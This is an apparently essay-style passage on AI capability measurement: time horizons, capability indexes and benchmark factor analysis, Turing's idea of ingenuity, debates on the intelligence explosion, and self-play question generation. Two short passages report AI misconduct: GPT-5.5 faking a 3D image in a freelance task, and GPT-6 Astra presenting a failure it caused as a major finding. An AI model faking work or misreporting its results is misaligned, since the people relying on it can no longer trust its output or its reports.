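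Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. A better model with a horizon of two hours and a curve of the same shape will succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The formula is essentially the same as Epoch AI's, except that it uses the logarithm of human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from the scores.

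Time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. But this ratio compares task lengths, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model with the longer horizon is twice as intelligent. The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. That seems to hold on average within METR's tasks, but multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none.

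Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their index to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation, against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is some evidence that the index captures more than any one benchmark does. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models do better on both measures, and any two things that rise over time will correlate.

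Their line converts capability to time as follows, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

On the scale used in that paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of about four minutes and three hours. Each year the best models gained about 0.55 units, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear in capability but exponential in time horizon, much like the two measures of Bostrom's machines, so neither measure alone shows whether intelligence is exploding.

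A change in pace is easier to detect, because it appears as a bend in the line on both measures. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. METR's data showed a similar change that year, when the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to perhaps four. The method is prone to false alarms, though. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

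### Searching for a common factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests and found only one factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.73, and that their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by the number of adjustable values, or parameters. If all the correlations between tests were exactly 0.73, a single component would account for about 75% of the variance in scores.

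The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between these two studies as a sign that neither method is ready for AI. Factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble one for people, and the right set for machines may be different. The warning seems fair, but most later studies support Ilić and Gignac. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* summarises work by Kearns (2026), who also found that a single factor fitted the results on a public leaderboard. That factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared, and so for less than 72% of the total.

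In people, *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the total variance in test scores, so on these benchmarks AI models look more one-dimensional than people do.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis to examine what remains after the general factor. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that best captures what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline distinguishable from what random numbers would produce. It rose with scores for operating a computer and working as an office assistant, and fell with scores for understanding video and doing very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of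 models. The five models that ranked highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

This pattern barely passes a statistical test, but its persistence gives it more weight. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software across most generations of Claude, although the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. In Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, that weakness was less than about one point on the index.

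*One Capability or Many?* uses benchmark scores from 421 model configurations to test how many factors the scores contain and whether several factors predict a benchmark's results better than one general index does. The analysis leaves out each benchmark's results when estimating the factors used to predict them. The two tests gave conflicting results for benchmarks of economically valuable work. This can happen when a second factor is real but too small to improve predictions, or when a factor matters for only one benchmark and so may hardly show up in an analysis of all of them.

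### One ability, or many that rise together

A common factor among models could simply reflect when they were released. Suppose that developers improve mathematics and coding by entirely separate work, and that scores on each rise by ten points a year. Suppose also that scores on each subject vary among models released on the same day with a standard deviation of five points, and that the variations in the two subjects are unrelated. The correlation between mathematics and coding scores will then be zero among models released on the same day, and will be higher among models drawn from a longer period.

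| Models released evenly over | Correlation between mathematics and coding |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.75 |
| 6 years | 0.92 |

No ability in this example helps any other, but over three years the correlation is still as high as the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those of different types. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about these correlations, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost anything.

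Size has a similar effect, since a larger model trained on more text gets better at both law and chemistry. The number of parameters has a correlation of 0.6 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 36% of the variance in that factor. Models also share much of their training data, and many on public leaderboards are retrained versions of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

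This evidence does not rule out a general ability. Larger models might do better at everything because size improves one ability that every task uses. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, and every skill rises with it. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want all the skills and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

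There are past examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. According to the analysis, Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training material for particular industries is, on the same analysis, stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if skill in one industry carried over to the next. But developers might be buying the material because it also improves other skills.

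The obvious experiment is to train a model on one skill and see what else improves. The analysis suggests a cheaper one: find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for it.

Even in the contingent world, every skill could keep improving as long as developers had the data, computing power and money to improve each one. But improving one skill would not by itself improve the others, so the common factor could not support an argument that assumes it would. The correlations among AI models have the same weakness as those among people.

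Comparing the index's progress across fields can't settle the question either. Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index. These versions would not reveal a Flynn effect in models, with one ability improving faster than another over the years.

### Strong and weak results from the same model

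OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes close to full marks on some of the hardest benchmarks and does poorly on others.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks done by operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | about 21% |

The first three figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, gives 97.6% for FrontierMath. The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Its table also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

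The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A model has to do the whole job, and succeeds if graders judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people have to do the grading because a judge must open the files in professional software and inspect them as a client would, which is one of the things AI models do worst. In one case GPT-5.5 faked a 3D image, and a judge could have caught it only by opening the project and looking at the geometry.

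The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because each test sets its own standard. The profile is uneven relative to human ability. Very few people could solve many Tier 4 problems, while professionals finish freelance projects every day, yet GPT-6 Astra is much better at Tier 4 problems than at freelance projects.

A single index can accommodate this by giving the freelance projects a higher difficulty than the mathematics. As Epoch AI notes in its study of Claude, the index reflects how hard tasks are on average for AI models rather than for people. If every model has the same odd profile, one factor can describe the differences between the models perfectly without reflecting the oddity. Colour vision is missing from *g* for the same reason. A strong common factor among AI models is therefore compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that machine intelligence is strange.

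Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen. The best model scored 2.5% in October 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported results in July of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, and by November the best score was 41.3%. This looks more like early progress on a hard benchmark than a fixed limit on what models can do. The rise fits Felten's forecast that machines will overtake people on one dimension after another, although it can't show that they will do so on every dimension.

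In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about the practical use of AI, defines a limited form of AGI as an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason, and Mollick finds that the weaknesses have become harder to describe.

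Judging research may be one of these weak spots. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in the table, scored below chance.

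Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts. So the best result in August was barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below 50% needn't mean that a model's judgement is worse than chance. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since people match them only about three times in four. But the models fell well short of the human figure, and nothing in these results suggests that the rapid gains elsewhere carried over to this task. A machine that designs better machines would need some ability of this kind to decide which ideas to try.

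### Models with the same index

Two of the leading models of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index but differed on some other broad measures.

| Measure | Which model was ahead |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | neither |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Fable 5.2, by 3 points |
| GDPx, tasks in 11 fields | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Epoch AI's own work | Fable 5.2, by 17 percentage points |

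The first two results are from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*. The third is from Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They built 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave no example of two minds that equally plausible measures would rank in opposite orders, but this pair is one. Either GDPx or Epoch AI's work could be a reasonable guide to general capability, even if GDPx is not the better test.

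For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), staff at Epoch AI gave six models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the group's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap, and no model fully met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

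In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described such failures in an earlier round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a major finding about the models. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on a checklist, and Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failed task. The models given these tasks did better at clearly defined ones, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

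GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65% in the October round. They were also close on the general index, at 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A near tie on the index thus accompanied a tie on work tasks in October and a wide gap in November. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so large differences on three or four tasks are enough to open a gap of 17 points.

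Lee also shows that two models with similar general scores can each be ahead in a different area. GPT-6 Astra's index was 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Near the middle of the curve, a three-point difference corresponds to about six percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 16 on one with ARC-AGI's. Like systems A and B in the earlier example, neither model dominates the other.

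A rough calculation shows how large a gap to expect between two models with the same index. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Suppose that scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predictions from the index will then typically be off by about 9 points, and the difference between two models with equal indexes will have a standard deviation of about 12. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one pair in six will differ by 17 points or more. The gap at Epoch AI is therefore unsurprising and consistent with the index. Scores on these benchmarks helped determine the index, so its errors on an unfamiliar kind of work would probably be larger.

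Averaged over 36 benchmarks, the same difference would have a standard deviation of only two points if the prediction errors were unrelated. An index can therefore predict a model's average very well and still be a poor guide to whether it can do a given job. The errors matter less when models are far apart. If the indexes imply a 50-point lead on some benchmark, as can happen between models released a few years apart, the weaker model would come out ahead only with an error of about four standard deviations in its favor. If two models are released in the same month and have nearly equal indexes, either is about equally likely to do better on any particular task.

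## What ingenuity is and whether it depends on new problems

AI models currently do better at well-defined tasks than at deciding what is worth doing. Alan Turing separated these two abilities in a footnote to his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). He left out "that most important faculty" which distinguishes interesting topics from uninteresting ones, and treated the mathematician as only deciding whether statements are true. He described mathematical reasoning as combining intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, such as that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that the intuitive steps become too simple to doubt.

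### Ingenuity and patience

A formal logic has fixed rules for moving from one statement to another, and it usually allows many steps at each point in a proof. Ingenuity means choosing the steps that lead to the desired theorem. But a machine can list everything that the rules can prove. Turing wrote that "ingenuity is replaced by patience" in this case, because someone who wants a particular theorem can wait for it to appear in the list.

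Trying every possible sequence of steps could take a very long time. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the rules allow ten options at each one. There are then 10^20 possible sequences, and a machine that checks a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. If a solver could always narrow the options to two, one of them right, about a million sequences would remain, and the same machine could check them in a thousandth of a second. Ingenuity in this sense is the ability to find an answer with less searching, and it matters only because time is limited.

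Patience also doesn't help if there is no proof to find. *On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006) quotes a lecture course that Kurt Gödel gave in 1939. Gödel imagined a machine with a crank that would eventually print every logically valid formula of a certain kind. But no machine can determine, for every formula of that kind, whether it is valid. Someone waiting for an invalid formula would turn the crank forever without learning that it would never appear.

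In everyday use, "ingenuity" often means finding a new way to look at a problem. One example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a chequered board of 64 squares after two opposite corners, both red, are cut off. One could try the possible arrangements, but there are nearly 13 million ways to cover even the full board. The ingenious approach is to notice that every domino covers one red square and one black. The cut board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the dominoes cannot cover it.

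Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses this puzzle to separate insight from step-by-step methods. The colouring argument works for boards of any size, whereas trying every arrangement settles the question for only one board, and even a full ten-by-ten board has about 259 billion coverings.

On Turing's account, the difference is smaller than it looks. The colouring argument is a proof, so it appears in the list of all proofs, probably much earlier than one that checks every arrangement. Here too, patience can replace ingenuity if the search goes through proofs instead of arrangements of dominoes. The clever part is choosing what to search. Roitblat borrows a comparison from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which someone looking for a diamond in a dark room stops groping around the floor and looks for the light switch.

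Knowledge can help shorten a search, which is the role Turing gave to ingenuity. In a Go program like AlphaGo, a trained network quickly identifies promising moves, and a search works out where they lead. The network contains knowledge from past games, so the program has fewer moves to search. This knowledge is not a ready method, but it is far more useful than no guidance. So the line between stored knowledge and flexible reasoning is probably blurred in practice, even though clear cases of each are easy to tell apart.

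### Experiments on insight and creativity

Knowledge can also make a problem harder to solve. The psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix small candles to a door (*On Problem-Solving*, 1945). The objects on the table included tacks and little boxes, and the solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven people who saw the boxes empty solved the problem, but only three of the seven who saw them with things inside did. Adamson (1952) repeated the experiment with larger groups, and the success rates were 86% with empty boxes and 41% with filled ones.

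Duncker's explanation was that people who see a box used as a container find it hard to think of it as a shelf. *Immunity to Functional Fixedness in Young Children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) found that this effect slowed six- and seven-year-olds on a similar problem but not five-year-olds. The older children presumably knew more about what boxes are for. The result doesn't show that five-year-olds are more ingenious in general. Success at a single new problem is a noisy sign of underlying ability because it depends a good deal on how the problem looks and what the solver already believes.

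Some psychologists think insight is a process of its own. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before the answer came. This shows that people can't feel their progress on insight problems, but they could still be making it. A combination lock also gives no sign of progress until the last number is right, yet ordinary trial and error will open it.

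Differences between people are better evidence on whether ingenuity is a separate ability. *Much Ado About Aha!* (Chuderski and Jastrzębski, 2018) found that people who did well on insight problems tended strongly to do well on tests of reasoning and working memory. If ingenuity were a separate ability, people who are good at insight problems would often be mediocre at ordinary reasoning.

The results are different for creative thinking. In tests of divergent thinking, people give many ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick, instead of one right answer. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021), Gerwig and colleagues combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of about 34,600 people and found an overall correlation of 0.25 with intelligence. If scores follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will have the higher creativity score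 only about 58% of the time. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 for originality scores from test-takers who had been told to be creative.

Having original ideas is partly separate from general intelligence in people, but solving unfamiliar puzzles is not. The result about puzzles matters more here, because ingenuity, in the sense of finding a way through a problem, requires an idea that works. Someone could list fifty uses for a brick and still fail to work out how to attach a candle to a door. Neither kind of test measures the ability Turing mentioned in his footnote, because the psychologist chooses the problem.

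Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, proposed a test of ingenuity for robots, named after a television hero who escapes from danger with paper clips and duct tape. They distinguish everything a robot of a given type could perceive and do from the portion the robot knows about. In a MacGyver problem, the robot can't reach the goal with what it knows, but could reach it with everything a robot of its type could perceive and do. Whether a problem is new to a given robot is therefore a matter of fact.

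In one of their examples, a robot has to move a block without touching it. It knows how to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, but no sequence of these actions solves the problem. If it discovers that a towel can cover the block and that it can push things, it can solve the problem easily. In another example, a loose screw has to be tightened without a screwdriver. A coin fits the slot, and pliers can hold the coin if the screw is in a deep hole.

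Turing's patient searcher couldn't solve the block problem, because the step it needs isn't on its list. It would first have to experiment with the towel. Patience can still help if the possibilities are finite, since a robot that tries everything with every object will eventually find the answer. But Sarathy and Scheutz prove that, in general, even finding out whether one is facing a MacGyver problem can take an impractical amount of computation. Their paper describes the test but doesn't try it on any robot, so it makes the idea of ingenuity more exact without adding evidence about who has it.

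### Four claims about new problems

"Ingenuity depends on new problems" could mean any of four things:

- No one can show ingenuity without a new problem.
- No one can measure it without new problems.
- It ends when new problems run out.
- It can't develop without them.

The claim about showing ingenuity is true by definition, but it is about using an ability, not having it. Someone who can swim still has that ability while sitting on a train. With software, we can even have good evidence of an ability that a system has never used. If one copy of a program solves a problem that was new to it, an identical copy that has never faced a new problem has the same ability.

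The claim about measurement is also true, and it causes practical trouble. A solved problem becomes routine for anyone who remembers the solution. Sarathy and Scheutz even require a robot that passes their test to solve similar problems more efficiently afterwards. Suppose a test has 100 problems. A solver has ready methods for 30 of them and works out how to solve half of the rest, so it scores 65. If it then learns methods for another 40 from books and still solves half of the rest, it will score 85, although it has become no more ingenious.

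Roitblat similarly argues that language models can repeat the solutions to famous insight problems because people have published them, so a correct answer doesn't show how the model got it. He also said in 2025 that the models couldn't solve insight problems with no known answer. This is no longer true, because AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Once test-takers know how to solve one kind of problem, a test of ingenuity needs a new kind, because fresh examples of the old kind are routine. Someone who knows the colouring argument, for example, can apply it routinely to boards of different sizes with two red corners missing. The new kind of problem has to be new only to the person or machine taking the test, so examiners can reuse an old problem for as long as they can keep it secret. Difficulty in measuring an ability doesn't limit the ability itself.

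Noughts and crosses illustrates what could happen to ingenuity if new problems ran out. The game has 5,478 possible positions, and a player with a table of the best move in each will never meet a new problem in it. Such a player may be very ingenious elsewhere but has no use for ingenuity in this game. If every possible problem were already solved in this way, ingenuity would make no difference to anything. It might also fade, as unused skills do in people, or engineers might remove it from a machine to save computing power.

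That would end ingenuity's usefulness, though the ability might remain. The distinction would hardly matter to someone who cares about results, unless new problems later began to appear again, for example after a change in the climate or the arrival of a competitor. A system with only a table of answers could not solve them. Whether new problems could ever run out depends on mathematics and physics.

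The claim about development is the most important of the four for an intelligence explosion, because it would make growth in ability depend on something outside the mind. This empirical claim is partly right. Sieg quotes Turing's later remark that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". Turing thought that people need about 20 years to absorb the techniques of others before they can perhaps make a few discoveries of their own. Most of the problems they work on in those years are new only to them, so people can become ingenious by working on problems that earlier generations have already solved.

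New problems may not be enough to develop ingenuity, either. Working-memory training has failed to improve other abilities, which suggests that it also matters which problems a person meets.

Each mind also doesn't have to meet new problems itself. A copy of a trained AI model is immediately as good at unfamiliar tasks as the original. An engineer can also make a machine better at problems it has never seen by giving it more memory. Something in the history of such a machine had to deal with new problems, but that could be an earlier model or the engineer. The claim that ingenuity depends on new problems therefore applies better to the whole process that produces minds than it applies to any single mind.

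### How far surroundings limit a mind

Several critics of the intelligence explosion start from a claim similar to the one about development. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Francis Heylighen (2012) argued that intelligence depends on constant exchange with the world through the senses and action, so a closed system could not make itself superhuman. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technology.

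Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, AI "can simply build them in". His argument applies equally to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. Engineers could also simulate a mind and its physical and cultural surroundings, though this would take more computing power than simulating the mind alone. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion to a halt. Chalmers answers that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, which such a machine would have.

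This is a good answer to the charge that AI must be a brain in a vat, but building an environment once may not be enough. If minds improve only by meeting problems that are hard for them, their surroundings have to get harder as they get better. A fixed simulation might provide harder problems only for a while, whereas an environment full of other improving minds might keep providing them by itself.

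François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, two years before he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence at all. On this view, improving an AI's brain without changing its surroundings won't make it more intelligent, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt won't increase its output.

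Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that we can infer from this how much it needs. An AI might have to learn to use an octopus's body, for example, but if that took three days, the delay would hardly matter.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. Before any tosses this is one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, a fixed prediction of 73% is better at first, but the learning rule nearly matches it within a couple of hundred tosses and also works for other coins. A person can also spot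 patterns, such as one head and two tails repeating, where the rule would settle on one third. Yudkowsky takes this as a rough order of generality, from the fixed prediction to the learning rule to the person, with each able to handle more of the patterns found in the real world.

The order doesn't need a precise scale, and it shows how general learning ability can make up for a lack of specific experience. But we can get more data from a coin at any time by tossing it again, which isn't true of an experiment on human ageing.

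Yudkowsky also replies that Chollet's arguments would have ruled out people. Chimpanzees live in an environment too, and the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. This is a strong reply to the idea that surroundings set a fixed limit, since better brains evidently made a great difference. Chollet could answer that people with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building rockets either. Both observations seem right. Rockets required both a better brain and a long accumulation of tools and knowledge, and we can't infer from the history of one species how quickly a different kind of mind could accumulate those tools and that knowledge.

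Yudkowsky's best evidence on that question is AlphaGo Zero. People had refined their play of Go over a very long time, with masters teaching pupils and recording their games. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days, and surpassed them all. Chollet had written that intelligence can expand only if the mind develops together with its environment. AlphaGo Zero fits that description, because its environment was an opponent that improved exactly as fast as it did. Its success is strong evidence against the idea that such a process must take a civilisation centuries. However, Go's rules automatically determine the winner of every game, and few other subjects provide similar feedback.

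Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about a quantity that one could in principle measure. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress would speed up perhaps fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for some of their experiments. If *w* is the share of research time spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, the overall speed-up is 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000).

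| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up from thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

A fiftyfold speed-up means waiting takes up just under 2% of the time. Chollet's claim would require a share closer to 90%. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measures this share. It also isn't fixed, since researchers who could think that fast would choose projects with fewer slow experiments, as Yudkowsky expects.

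The forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises a different worry, that people treat intelligence as a black box that produces novelty. It compares intelligence to a searchlight that helps find things nobody knew to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the light's reach grows faster than the gaps between discoveries.

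Suppose the light reaches 10 units and the next discovery is 5 units away. If each discovery extends the reach by 20% and each gap is 30% longer than the last, progress stops after nine discoveries. If the percentages are swapped, progress never stops. The post gives no evidence for either case, but it does show that "smarter minds discover more" isn't enough for an explosion, because that is true in both.

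The author also says that real novelty depends on luck, for intelligent designers as much as for evolution. Even if this is right, making more attempts improves the odds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a million will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. A fast machine can make enough attempts for success to be likely, provided that it can recognise a success. The author asks why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, later did so.

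### Machines that set their own problems

If a machine could invent its own new problems, it would need much less from its surroundings. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent problems about small computer programs and solve them. In one type of problem, the model gets a program and an input and has to work out the output. For example, a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1. In the other types, the model has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

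The same model proposes problems and solves them. It gets a reward for each correct answer. For proposing a problem, it gets 1 minus its success rate on that problem, or nothing if it always or never solves it. A problem it solves in one attempt out of eight gives a reward of 0.875, and one it solves in four out of eight gives 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, and it has to find harder ones as it improves.

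After training only on programs it had written itself, a model with seven billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 points on mathematics tests. A version that already specialised in code gained 15.2 points from the same kind of training. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The best system's combined average for mathematics and code was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples.

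The experiment also gives some evidence about whether gains in one ability spread to others, which correlations between benchmarks can't show. The models trained on code and improved at mathematics. But models that other researchers had trained on code in the usual way gained only 0.65 points in mathematics, so the spread depends on exactly what a model practises. The models had also read a vast amount of human text before the experiment, and "zero" refers only to the problems used afterwards. Some of the gain may come from learning to use existing knowledge more reliably.

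The problems were new to the model, because it often failed at them, but the computer that ran the code worked out the outputs by pure routine. This is unusually convenient, since routine computation produces the answers and the model learns to reach them with less of it. The method works only where a machine can check answers with little computation.

Without such a check, self-set problems tend to go wrong. In a system called R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the questioner scores highest when about half the answers match it. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds and then tested their own version, R-Quest.

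| Stage | Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 |
| R-Zero at its best, in round three | 49.1 |
| R-Zero after ten rounds | 34.6 |
| R-Quest after ten rounds | 51.9 |

To find out why R-Zero got worse, Li and colleagues had a stronger model examine 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. In round one, 76.5% of the questions made sense. By round five only 39.5% did, and the rest had contradictory assumptions, missing information or other flaws. This is probably a result of the reward, which doesn't distinguish confusing questions from hard ones because answers to both tend to disagree. The filter that picks questions for training made the problem worse, and only about 28% of the questions it kept made sense.

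The questions were also repetitive. Of 200 that had passed the filter in round five, 59.5% belonged to three types, so a person who had mastered those types would find more than half of the questions routine. R-Zero has a penalty for repetition, but it compares wording. It treated the most common type as 22 different groups because the questioner had changed the numbers and phrasing. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this pattern the "diversity illusion" and identifies it as a cause of collapse.

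Invalid questions and repetitive ones each make training less effective. Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first model scored 46.5, hardly better than with no training, and the second scored 49.9. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that keeping the problems varied improved an eight-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points on average. This directly supports the claim that ability develops better with new problems, at least in models of this size.

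R-Quest adds a check for each kind of fault. The solver first learns to recognise invalid questions. Then a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, and rejects it if any of them is the same type. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is its type, and about a 6% chance if 30% is. Within five rounds, training on mathematics questions also raised the model's scores on code and general reasoning by about four points each.

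This is less independent than it sounds, because the solver learned to recognise invalid questions from the judgements of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. A question also counts as "new" if it merely differs from eight other questions in the batch, so the same type could come back in every round. R-Quest was still at its best in the tenth round, which is encouraging, but ten rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue or level off.

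The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes stability as the central finding of research on self-play with language models. It also mentions that long conversations between models drift towards the same few states whatever the topic. The difference from Go may lie in the rules. In Go, an improved opponent automatically creates positions the player has never faced, and the rules guarantee that each is a legitimate problem. There is no such guarantee when a model writes questions in English. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), the model tends to favour tidy tasks that resemble its training data and to neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors and unusual logical paradoxes.

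One remedy is to give the model outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a system called SPICE, in which the model bases its questions on passages from a collection of documents. The documents supply subjects the model might not have thought of and something to check answers against. The questions can then be as varied as the documents, but those that no document can answer would need an experiment.

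## Limits set by logic, computation and physics

A collection of documents contains only so many problems, so a system that draws its questions from one could eventually use it up. A limit on the supply of problems in general would be different from a limit on the ability to solve them. A solver might run out of problems even if it could improve forever, or reach the limit of its ability and still face an endless supply of problems it can't solve.

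### Questions that no system can settle

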